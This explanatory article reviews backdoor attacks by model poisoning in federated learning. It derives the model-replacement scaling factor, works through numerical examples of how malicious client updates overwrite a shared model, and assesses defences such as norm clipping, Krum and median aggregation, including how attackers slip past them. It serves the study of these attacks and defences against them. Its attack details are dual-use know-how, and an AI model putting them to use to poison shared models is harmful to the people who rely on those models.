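# Backdoor attacks by model poisoning in horizontal federated learning: model replacement, stealth and distributed attacks

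## Horizontal federated learning, backdoors and how they are measured

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central computer, which merges the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the most useful data (photographs and everything a person types, including passwords) is also the data people least want to upload.

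Each party sends the central server a model without showing how it was made, so a dishonest party can mount a backdoor attack by sending one with a hidden fault. If the fault survives the merging, the shared model gives an answer the attacker chose on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, and works normally on all other inputs.

### One training round

The parties are clients, the central computer is the server, and the shared model at a given round is the global model. A round goes like this:

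1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes.
3. The client sends back its update, meaning the difference between the model it ended with and the global model it started from.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the global model, and starts again.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the paper that brought backdoors into this field, write it as

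G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

G(t) is the list of the global model's weights at round t. L_i is client i's model after local training, so L_i − G(t) is that client's update. The sum runs over the m clients the server selected for the round, and n is the total number of clients. The server sets the global learning rate η, which controls how far the global model moves in one round.

If η equals n/m, the fraction in front of the sum becomes 1/m and the new global model is exactly the average of the trained models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues nearly met this condition in a word-prediction experiment with about 80,000 Reddit users as clients, 100 of them per round and η = 800. For images they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten per round and η = 1. In that setup each update is multiplied by 1/100, so if one client's training raises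 a weight by 0.5, that client's update raises the global model's weight by 0.005. An attacker's update is diluted in the same way, so some attackers multiply theirs by a scaling factor before sending it.

McMahan and colleagues' original version gives more weight to clients with more examples. This is sensible if all clients are honest, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a dishonest client can gain influence by overstating the size of its data set.

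Every selected client begins from the same global model in step 1 because averaging the weights of neural networks can work poorly when they start from different ones. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone.

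### Rows, columns and uneven data

"Horizontal" describes how the clients' data fit together. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, picture all the data as one table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. In horizontal federated learning every client has the same columns and different rows. Their example is a pair of regional banks, which might look like this (the figures are invented):

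| Client | Customer | Monthly income | Missed payments | Repaid the loan (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern bank | N-1 | 2,900 | 0 | yes |
| Northern bank | N-2 | 1,700 | 3 | no |
| Southern bank | S-1 | 4,100 | 1 | yes |
| Southern bank | S-2 | 2,200 | 0 | yes |

Vertical federated learning instead splits the table by columns. For example, a bank and an online shop in the same city may hold different information about the same people. According to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023), most research on attacks concerns horizontal federated learning.

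Clients whose data have the same features can still hold different mixes of examples. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food. If all the examples were assigned to clients at random, a model's error on any one client's data would, on average, equal its error on all the data. This is the independent and identically distributed (IID) case. Real clients' data sets follow different distributions, so they are non-IID, and a model's error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily poor guide to its error on all the data.

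Researchers mostly work with public data sets, so they have to create this unevenness themselves, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew class shares for each client from this distribution and gave the client images in those proportions. With a very large concentration parameter α, all clients get the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client gets images of only one class. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 clients, 500 each. With five clients per round and one local pass, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell to around 35% as the split grew more skewed, compared with 86.0% for a model trained centrally. Adding momentum at the server, which carries part of the previous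 rounds' updates into the next, kept accuracy above 75%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a Dirichlet split with α = 0.9 for their images, as did *FedBAP* (2025), a paper on a defence. The same α can mean a far more uneven split in one paper than in another, because papers define it differently. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α. With ten equally common classes and α = 0.5, two random images from the same client show the same class about 70% of the time under the first definition and 25% of the time under the second, compared with 10% for evenly mixed data.

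Honest updates from uneven data already differ a good deal from one another, which helps an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that to learn from unusual clients, a server has to accept unusual updates, and a malicious update can pass as one of them.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that activates it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' running example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but classifies other cars and actual birds correctly.

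NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that aim only to damage a model as availability poisoning. These attacks lower performance on all inputs, and the owner can usually see the damage in the ordinary accuracy figures. In distributed training, attacks that try to stop the model from converging at all are often called Byzantine attacks. A backdoor affects only a small set of inputs, so someone who watches overall accuracy has little chance of noticing it.

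Adversarial examples are another related kind of attack. Without changing the model, the attacker alters an input at the time of use to move it across an existing boundary between two classes. A backdoor attack shifts the boundary itself during training.

Triggers come in two main kinds. A semantic trigger is a property of what an image shows or how a sentence is worded, so nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use. Besides green cars, of which CIFAR-10 contains 30 images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used cars with racing stripes (21 images) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12 images). In the word-prediction task, the trigger was the beginning of a sentence, and the backdoored model suggested the attacker's word to finish it. The attacker can choose a common feature, so that the backdoor activates without further action, or a rare one, such as a particular hat, so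 that it activates only when the attacker wants.

A pixel-pattern trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to digital images, both during training and when the model is later used. Any image can carry the mark, whatever it shows. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of distributed backdoor attacks that includes 875 training runs of its own, used four bars in the top-left corner of the image, each one pixel high and, on CIFAR-10, six pixels wide.

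Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel patterns strictly weaker than adversarial examples, since the attacker has to interfere both in training and at the time of use, while an adversarial example requires interference only at the time of use. That seems a bit harsh, because a fixed pattern works on many images with no further computation, whereas an adversarial change typically has to be computed afresh for each input. Their case for semantic triggers is better. An attacker who wants cars to read a certain billboard advertisement as a stop sign would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards if he used adversarial changes, but wouldn't have to alter any if he used a semantic backdoor.

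### What the attacker controls

In most of this literature, the attacker has taken over one or a few clients, for instance phones infected with malware. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a compromised client's training data and its local training, including the learning rate and the number of passes. The attacker can also change the trained model's weights before submitting it, and can vary all of this from round to round, but does not control how the server combines the updates or how the other clients train.

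Yang and colleagues (2019) describe horizontal systems as typically assuming honest participants and a server that may be curious about their data. Research on backdoors usually assumes the reverse, a trusted server and untrusted clients. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, also assumes that the server sees every update in the clear. This assumption does not hold under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

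The attacker also does not normally choose which rounds it joins. If the server picks ten of 100 clients each round, each client takes part in a tenth of the rounds on average; in the Reddit experiment, it was about one round in 830. The attacker can wait, because clients may go on updating a federated model for as long as it is in service. An attack is single-shot if each attacking client submits one malicious update, and repeated if the clients submit malicious updates over many rounds. Experimenters commonly start the attack once the global model has converged, as in *BackFed* and the work of Lian and colleagues, so their results apply to attacks on mature models.

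Control of the data is the weakest of the four powers. In data poisoning, the attacker only alters training examples, for instance by relabelling green cars as birds, and then trains as instructed. Model poisoning means manipulating the local training or the update itself. Many attacks combine the two, and Xie and colleagues define backdoor injection as tampering with both data and updates.

In 2018, the second step seemed to account for nearly all of the attack's effect. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model-poisoning attack did as well with 1% of the clients as data poisoning did with 20%, and a single round of data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor. Later surveys repeat this conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, write that data poisoning is rarely used alone because averaging cancels most of its effect.

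Lian and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is too sweeping. They controlled four clients in 100, and the server sampled these like any others over 200 rounds. In calibration runs with the complete trigger, the four clients put it on part of their data, trained for the same two passes as everyone else and sent their updates unscaled. That was enough for at least 90% attack success on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed below 90% even with six passes. A difference in η may partly explain the gap between the 2018 and 2026 results. Lian and colleagues' server took a plain average of the ten selected models, so a selected attacker's update had a weight of one tenth, ten times its weight in the 2018 image experiment. The two studies also used different triggers and attack lengths, so comparing them is not enough to isolate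 the effect of η.

### Attack success, main-task accuracy and persistence

Main-task accuracy, which some papers call clean accuracy, is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or backdoor accuracy in some papers, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's target output. Persistence is the attack success rate after benign clients have trained for some rounds since the last malicious update.

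In an invented example, a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, the target class is "bird", and the trigger is a pixel pattern. Main-task accuracy is the share of the 10,000 unmodified images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success is the share of the 9,000 non-bird images that the model classifies as birds once the pattern is added.

| Model (invented figures) | Correct on 10,000 ordinary images | Called "bird" among 9,000 triggered images |
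|---|---|---|
| Never attacked | 9,230 (92.3%) | 90 (1%) |
| Just after the last malicious update | 9,200 (92.0%) | 8,550 (95%) |
| After 100 further benign rounds | 9,225 (92.3%) | 3,600 (40%) |

The attacked model can score both 92% and 95% because no image in the ordinary test carries the pattern. Semantic triggers do appear in ordinary test sets, but rarely. If five of the 10,000 images showed green cars and the model got all five wrong, main-task accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points, less than the expected difference between two honest training runs.

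Leaving out images of birds, the target class, matters because a model with no backdoor can still recognise them, which raises its measured backdoor accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that a failed pixel-pattern attack had a "backdoor accuracy" of 10% because a tenth of the images were birds. Lian and colleagues count only images whose true class is not the target. Nguyen and colleagues' formula divides by all the targeted inputs, without this exclusion.

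For each semantic trigger in the 2018 image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three photographs out of the attacker's training data and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. Because the test images come from only three photographs, a score near 100% is good evidence that the model learned the backdoor but much weaker evidence that the backdoor works on green cars in general.

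Papers also differ in when they measure attack success, which can vary from round to round. *FedBAP* reports both the average over the last 20 rounds and the highest single-round value among them. The highest value is always at least as high as the average, so a paper that reports only one of these figures is hard to compare with a paper that reports only the other.

Persistence is commonly written as ASR-t, the attack success rate t rounds after the attack ends. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), a paper on a longer-lasting attack, uses it to measure durability. Lian and colleagues count t from the last round in which the server aggregates a malicious update, and ask for main-task accuracy from the same round to be reported alongside ASR-t. In their own experiments they measured at 0, 25, 50 and 100 rounds. They call success during the attack "exposure", because the backdoor has had no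 chance to fade while the model still receives malicious updates every few rounds. Of the 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors they reviewed, 12 report no period with only benign clients, so the high success rates in those 12 are not evidence that the backdoor would last.

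## Model replacement: how one scaled update can overwrite the shared model

An attacker who trains a backdoored model and submits it unchanged gains very little, because averaging shrinks the update to η/n of its size and the benign clients soon undo its effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach. They point out that it works against systems that apply each participant's update directly to the shared model, so it fails in federated learning because of the averaging.

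Model replacement keeps averaging from diluting the attacker's update. The attacker multiplies its update by n/η before sending it. The server's scaling by η/n cancels this, so the shared model becomes the attacker's model, or something close to it, in a single round.

### Deriving the scaling factor

Let G be the current global model, X the backdoored model the attacker has trained, L the model it submits, and B the sum of the benign clients' updates in the same round. The averaging rule becomes

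G_new = G + (η/n) [(L − G) + B]

The attacker wants G_new to equal X. Putting X on the left and solving for L gives

L = (n/η)(X − G) + G − B

The attacker has G, because the server sent it, and X, because it trained X itself. It does not have B, since benign clients send their updates to the server and not to each other. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop B, on the grounds that benign updates nearly cancel each other out once the global model is close to convergence. That leaves

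L = γ(X − G) + G, with γ = n/η

where γ is the scaling factor. Substituting this L into the averaging rule shows what dropping B costs:

G_new = X + (η/n) B

The new global model misses X by exactly the step that the benign updates would have produced without the attacker. For a general scaling factor the result is

G_new = G + (γη/n)(X − G) + (η/n) B

so γη/n is the fraction of the distance from G to X that the attacker covers. An attacker who uses half of n/η gets halfway.

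*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacks divided among several clients, reportedly prints the factor upside down, as η/N. That would have to be a misprint, because if η/n is 0.01, it would shrink the attacker's update to a hundredth of its size before the server shrank it again.

### One weight, worked through

For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the global model and 0.80 in the attacker's model, with η/n = 0.01. The attacker wants to raise the weight by 0.30.

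| Scaling factor γ | Weight the attacker submits | Sum of benign updates B | New global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unscaled) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 50 | 15.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 30.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 (unscaled) | 0.80 | −1.8 | 0.485 |
| 100 | 30.50 | −1.8 | 0.782 |

In the last two rows, nine benign clients each send an update that would lower the weight by 0.2. After aggregation, these updates lower the shared weight by 0.018 in total, six times the 0.003 that the unscaled attack adds, so the weight ends up lower than it started. The scaled attack adds 0.30, so the weight still rises by 0.282, which is 94% of the way to the attacker's target.

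If the server instead takes a plain average of the ten selected models, η/n is 0.1, and the attacker needs a scaling factor of only 10 and submits 3.50. But the benign clients also have ten times as much influence, so the same nine updates lower the weight from 0.80 to 0.62. A smaller η/n therefore requires a more extreme update from the attacker but makes the attack less sensitive to the other clients' updates.

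### When benign updates do not cancel

A converged model hardly changes from round to round, even though each client's update still moves it towards that client's own data. The updates must therefore roughly cancel out across all clients. They need not cancel out among the few clients that the server picks in a given round, so some remainder is always left.

A rough calculation gives the size of the remainder. If benign updates to a weight scatter independently around zero with a typical size s, nine of them add up to about 3s and 99 to about 10s. Multiplying these sums by η/n, which was about 0.01 in both 2018 experiments, gives a remainder of about 0.03s for the image task, which had nine benign clients in the attacker's round, and 0.1s for the Reddit task, which had 99.

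Early in training, benign updates share a direction because all clients are still learning the same basic patterns. If the updates were identical, the remainder would be 0.09s for images and nearly a full s for Reddit. The assumption that benign updates cancel therefore matters much more for Reddit, where the server's rule is close to a plain average.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, repeated the derivation for a server that takes a plain average of all N clients in every round, which gives a scaling factor of N. In their experiments, the benign updates did not cancel during training as the derivation assumes, so they replaced N with an adjustable factor between 1 and N. They also found that the attacker needed a higher factor when the clients' data sets were more alike. They do not explain why, but similar clients may produce similar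 updates, which add up when they oppose the backdoor.

Even though the replacement was inexact, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on average on Fashion-MNIST before Wu and colleagues applied their defence. But their attacker took part in every round, so it could compensate by trying again, which an attacker with only one round cannot do.

### What else the attack needs

The attacker needs to know the ratio n/η, at least approximately. If the server weights updates by the number of examples each client reports, the right factor is the inverse of the share given to the attacker's update. The server must also add the updates without shrinking large ones or discarding outliers. If two attackers replace the model in the same round without coordinating, they overshoot, because each supplies the full distance alone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had attackers selected in the same round divide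 the update between them.

Replacement also copies any faults in X into the shared model, so X has to perform well on the ordinary task. An attacker who starts from a converged global model already has most of the accuracy it needs, but its own training can damage the model. For the semantic triggers, Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker 640 ordinary images, the same number as every other client. For a pixel-pattern trigger, the attacker needed 20,000, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. That is about 30 times what a normal client held, and 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The pixel-pattern result is therefore much weaker evidence than the green-car results of what one compromised phone could do.

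### A single malicious update in the 2018 experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on the two tasks introduced earlier. The image classifier was a ResNet-18, a common network for images, with 2.7 million weights. The attacker mixed trigger images and ordinary ones in every training batch so that the model would learn to distinguish, for example, green cars from other cars.

For word prediction, the clients were the 83,293 Reddit users with between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017. The network had ten million weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An ordinary client trains the model to predict every word, but the attacker trained it to predict only the last word of the trigger sentence. This kept X close to G, which helped preserve the model's ordinary accuracy.

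The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks. (With 83,293 clients and η = 800, the exact ratio is 104, so the Reddit attacker covered about 96% of the distance.)

In the single-shot runs, the attacker took part in one round, with five benign rounds before it and 95 after. Attack success jumped to almost 100% right after the malicious update and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy did not fall. An attack counts as successful in the paper if the backdoor works well for at least one round. This is a lenient standard, but the backdoors generally lasted much longer.

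How long the backdoors lasted depended on the trigger. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the benign clients' images, so benign training overwrites that backdoor sooner. Sentence backdoors faded faster if the trigger was a common phrase or the target word was rare. Both were true of "like driving", completed with "Jeep", but that backdoor still worked for more than 20 rounds.

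On CIFAR-10, attack success dropped soon after the attack and then rose again without any further malicious updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate. Training at that rate produces a backdoored model very close to the old global model, where most neighbouring models lack the backdoor. Benign clients take larger steps and move the global model away from that point. But the attack has already shifted the global model in the direction of the backdoor, so later training is likely to reach a backdoored model again.

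The word-prediction models showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, make up 94% of the weights in these models. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so if the trigger sentence is rare, benign clients seldom change the weights that hold the backdoor.

The image experiment makes the backdoor look more persistent than it otherwise would, partly because Bagdasaryan and colleagues removed every image with the trigger from the benign clients' data. No benign client was therefore training the model to label green cars correctly. They report that the attack still succeeds if benign clients have similar images, but that the backdoor fades faster. According to Wu and colleagues, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) showed that correctly labelled examples in benign clients' data do not prevent such backdoors.

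The other is how slowly the server updates the global model. With η = 1 and ten of 100 clients selected, each benign round moves the global model only a tenth of the way to the average of the selected models. Ninety-five such rounds retrain the model much less than 95 rounds of plain averaging would, so the number of rounds a backdoor survived on CIFAR-10 does not apply to a server that averages fully. The Reddit result does not have this problem because the server there came close to plain averaging.

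One update can also carry several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a single model to respond to ten trigger sentences, and each backdoor reached at least 90% success immediately after replacement. The added backdoors increased the norm of the update, and a larger update is easier to notice.

### Repeated attacks and the comparison with data poisoning

An attacker who controls more clients gets more chances to take part in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with data poisoning by averaging each attack's success over 100 rounds for different shares of malicious clients.

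| Task | Model replacement | Data poisoning with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1% of clients (1 of 100) | 20% of clients (20 of 100) |
| Reddit word prediction | 0.01% of clients (about 8 of 83,293) | 2.5% of clients (about 2,080), or 400 clients |

The 400 in the last cell comes from the paper's introduction, and the 2.5% comes from its results section. The two figures differ by a factor of five, and neither appears in the abstract of the version Bagdasaryan and colleagues published at AISTATS in 2020. Data poisoning needed 50 times as many clients as model replacement by the smaller figure, and about 260 times as many by the larger. Model replacement needs far fewer clients either way, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to quote.

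On Reddit, the "similar effect" was a mean attack success of 50%. The model's accuracy on ordinary words is at most about 20%, so it predicted the attacker's word after the trigger more reliably than it predicted other text.

The 50% figure looks a little high. With eight malicious clients and 100 clients selected each round, the server would pick one of the eight about once in 100 rounds. If selection is random and the backdoor never fades, the expected average success over those rounds is only about 36%, because the model has no backdoor until a malicious client is selected. Lucky selection could explain the difference. The result supports the claim that a handful of clients among tens of thousands can be enough, but the exact share needed for 50% success is uncertain.

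The CIFAR-10 comparison is more reliable in this respect, because a single malicious client takes part in about ten of the 100 rounds, and 20 data-poisoning clients submit an average of two backdoored models per round. However, the gap between 1% and 20% partly reflects the server's small η/n, which limited the effect of the unscaled updates.

### Smaller factors and different moments in training

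By the formula, an attacker who uses half the full scaling factor moves the shared model halfway from G to X. That halfway model may or may not have the backdoor, because a neural network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on word prediction, where full replacement required a factor of 100. That factor gave 100% attack success, and smaller factors still gave high success. An attacker can therefore use a smaller factor, which replaces the model only partly but makes the update smaller and the submitted model better at the ordinary task.

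Scaling factors well above 100 push the global model past X but did not break its main-task accuracy, so the attacker does not need to know n and η precisely. This tolerance is more useful to the attacker than the exact formula, because the operator of a real server has no reason to disclose how many clients it has.

To test the effect of timing, Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round training run. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds faded quickly, whereas those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

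The sum of benign updates also explains why a backdoor lasts longer when it is inserted near convergence. In early rounds, the model is still learning patterns common to the benign clients' data, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to a step large enough to overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and cancel out. Convergence therefore makes the replacement more exact and slows the repair afterwards. An attacker does better to wait for it, although an early attack can still do harm if people use the model before then.

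The timing test followed one backdoor on one task, so the 1,000-round mark is specific to that run. In other settings, the useful guide is how far benign clients still move the model each round.

### Later tests

Later work supports the basic contrast between scaled and unscaled updates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran single-shot attacks on four image data sets with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They attacked after the model had converged, using eight 24-pixel patterns of different shapes. They also ran a repeated attack in which one client submitted an unscaled malicious update in each of 200 rounds. The table shows attack success averaged over the eight patterns.

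| Data set | One unscaled update | One update scaled by 100 | Unscaled updates over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35% | 98.94% | 97.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.69% | 99.82% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.68% | 99.82% | 85.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.07% | 99.70% | 94.29% |

The scaled results for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are identical for all eight patterns. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. The paper also gives η as 0.01 in its main text and 0.1 in its appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the averaging formula divides by the number of clients in the round, and with ten clients, η = 0.1 makes the full scaling factor exactly 100. Neither problem undermines the main result, because the other two data sets show the same jump.

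The right-hand column shows that scaling mostly makes the attack faster. In the one-weight example, an attacker who doesn't scale the update moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance each round. If the benign clients left the weight alone, it would rise from 0.50 to 0.76 in 200 rounds. Lian and colleagues' success with unscaled updates is consistent with this.

The attack's success in later rounds varied more. On three of the data sets, it fell towards zero within 100 benign rounds. On CIFAR-10, it fell, began to rise again after about 20 rounds and reached nearly 70%, much like the dip and recovery in the 2018 results. In the 2024 runs, main-task accuracy dropped substantially in the attack round on all four data sets, which contradicts the earlier finding that replacement preserves it.

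Nguyen and colleagues then had eight independent attackers replace the model one after another, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly in its own round but had nearly vanished by the next attacker's round. On Tiny-ImageNet, 30 rounds after the last attack, that attacker's backdoor still scored 99.3%, but main-task accuracy was only 0.5%. A model that gives the same answer for every image would also score exactly 0.5% on the dataset's 200 classes, so the 99.3% probably reflects a ruined model rather than a working backdoor.

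### Is the attack realistic?

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) call model replacement "less realistic" than sending backdoored updates over many rounds. They argue that replacing the model undetected typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation.

They do not test this claim, and it is overstated. The attacker in the 2018 experiments had no control over aggregation. It needed to estimate how much the server would shrink its update, and the scaling-factor results show that a rough estimate is enough.

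The alternative is also demanding. In Wehbi and colleagues' experiments, the server selects 40 of 300 clients a round, and up to 30% of the participants are malicious, or as many as 12 per round. Nguyen and colleagues make nearly the opposite judgement about what is realistic, considering it impractical for an attacker to take part in round after round, and they return to scaling to shorten the attack. For someone who controls a few phones among tens of thousands, one scaled update is the more plausible plan, because the server may not pick any of those phones again for hundreds of rounds.

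The stronger part of the 2026 objection concerns the words "without detection". In the one-weight example, the attacker submits 30.50 while the benign clients submit values around 0.3. A server that can see individual updates and compare their sizes can flag the attacker's update as suspicious without using any information about backdoors.

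## What the server can check, and what that does to a scaled update

Length is only one of the things a server can look at. This table sorts the common checks by what the server observes.

| What the server observes | Examples | Effect on a malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each update | Norm clipping | Shrinks it to a set limit |
| Distance or angle between updates | Krum, the median, FLAME | Drops or outvotes it if it differs from the rest |
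| Accuracy of each submitted model on held-out data | A validation step | Drops it if the model does badly on ordinary inputs |
| Agreement with an update the server trusts | FLTrust | Ignores it if it points the wrong way |
| The combined model | Fine-tuning, CRFL | Weakens the backdoor after aggregation |

### Clipping the length of an update

The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm clipping leaves an update u alone if its norm is at most a limit M, and otherwise shrinks it to exactly M:

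clip(u) = u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

Clipping shrinks every entry of the update by the same factor, so the update keeps its direction. In the one-weight example, the global weight is 0.50 and the attacker submits 30.50, a deviation of 30. With the limit M = 1, the server cuts the deviation to 1 and then multiplies it by η/n = 0.01, so the weight moves by 0.01 instead of 0.30. Benign deviations of 0.2 are below the limit, so the server doesn't clip them.

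Scaling still helps the attacker a little, because an unscaled update would move the weight by only 0.003. But the update reaches the limit at a scaling factor of 3.3, so a larger factor gains nothing.

If the benign clients left the weight alone, the attacker would now need 30 malicious updates instead of one. In general, the number is about

(n/η) × ‖X − G‖ / M

where ‖X − G‖ is the distance from the global model to the backdoored one. The updates can come from 30 clients in one round, if the server selects that many, or from one client in 30 rounds. If the server picks ten of 100 clients each round, a single malicious client needs about 300 rounds to be among them 30 times.

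The benign clients' updates may also counteract the attacker's. In the earlier example, the nine benign clients lower the weight by 0.018 per round and one clipped attacker raises it by 0.01, so the weight still falls. With two attackers among the ten clients, the weight would rise, but by only 0.004 per round.

Some backdoors need updates with a larger norm than others. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, with a scaling factor of 80, teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious" took an update of norm 26.7, while completing "pasta from Astoria is" with "palatable" took one of norm 89.5. Rare trigger words and common target words reduce the norm. By the clipping formula, a norm limit of 15 would cut the effective scaling factor from 80 to about 45 for the first sentence and 13 for the second.

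A server can also add random noise to the combined update, which obscures small deliberate changes. Clipping updates and adding noise is the usual way to provide participant-level differential privacy, which guarantees that the trained model would be nearly the same without any one client. "Weak" differential privacy uses the same two steps but adds less noise than a real privacy guarantee requires.

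### Does clipping work?

The main early evidence for clipping comes from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), in which Ziteng Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The clients were 3,383 writers with about 100 digits each, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model classify 7s written by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Benign clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

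One attacker controlled 113 clients (3.3%), enough for one malicious update every round, and another controlled 11 (0.33%), enough for one every ten rounds. Without a defence, success depended largely on the share of clients the attacker controlled, and the attack weakened once that share fell below 1%. It also became harder as the number of chosen writers grew, because the model had to learn a more varied set of exceptions.

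Sun and colleagues then tried clipping limits of 3, 5 and 10 against the 3.3% attacker, who knew the limit and stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of benign updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped most of the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. Each update had a weight of about 1/30, so the attacker could move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding weak noise reduced the attack further at little cost. (The text gives the noise's variance as 0.025, while a caption gives 0.025 as its standard deviation. The first reading means about six times as much noise.)

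The 2018 results on participant-level differential privacy look much worse for the defender. Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied clipping and noise to word prediction with 1,000 clients per round. The attack still worked if at least 50 of them (5%) were malicious. Low clipping limits and heavy noise stopped it, but also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Getting 50 malicious clients into one round is much harder than getting one. An attacker with 1% of all clients would expect about ten in a round of 1,000 and would almost never get 50. The studies disagree about how much clipping harms performance on the ordinary task. On EMNIST, a limit of 3 was loose enough for nearly all benign updates but tight enough to hamper the attacker, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues found no such setting for word prediction.

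Norm clipping did worse in a later test. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked it on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of 20, which sent updates of exactly the permitted length. The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time, and they report that any limit low enough to prevent this would greatly reduce accuracy. They give their attacker unusual knowledge, including every benign update in the round, but this attack uses only the limit. The result does not overturn the 2019 one, because the task was different and the attacker's share was 5%, somewhat above the 3.3% on EMNIST, but it does show that a limit that works on digits may not work on other tasks. Clipping restricts only how much each malicious update adds, so a client that is selected repeatedly can add more each time.

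### Comparing updates with one another

Krum, a rule from 2017, uses one of the submitted models as the next global model instead of averaging them. If n clients submit models and the server expects at most f malicious ones, Krum adds up each model's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the model with the lowest total.

For example, suppose four benign clients submit 0.20, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85 for one weight, and an attacker submits 30.50. With f = 1, each total is the sum of a submission's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The attacker's total is 59.5 and the benign totals are between 0.45 and 0.65, so Krum rejects the attacker's model. If the attacker submits 0.52 instead, its total is 0.25, the lowest of the five, and Krum selects its model.

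A real model has millions of weights, so a backdoored model can still be close to the others overall. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this in a round with 1,000 clients. The benign models were widely scattered, and an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of the clients could submit a backdoored model close to the current global model and have it chosen with high probability. Krum does not average models, so the attacker did not need to scale the update. Krum therefore stops crude model replacement, but a careful attacker's model can still become the new global model. Krum also exposes the chosen client, because the server can partly reconstruct the client's training data from its model.

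The median is the middle of the submitted values, taken separately for each weight. With submissions of 0.20, 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 and 30.50, the median is 0.65, while a plain average would be 6.52. If the attacker submitted a million instead of 30.50, the median would still be 0.65. But the median also discards updates from honest clients whose data are unusual, and in the 2018 experiments it lowered word-prediction accuracy even without an attack.

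Small shifts in the median can also add up. In a network with 2.7 million weights, moving every weight by 0.001 moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 1.6. Fenaux and colleagues exploited this against the median of means, a variant that averages random groups of updates and then takes the median of the group averages. This defence withstood one malicious client in 20 but failed against two.

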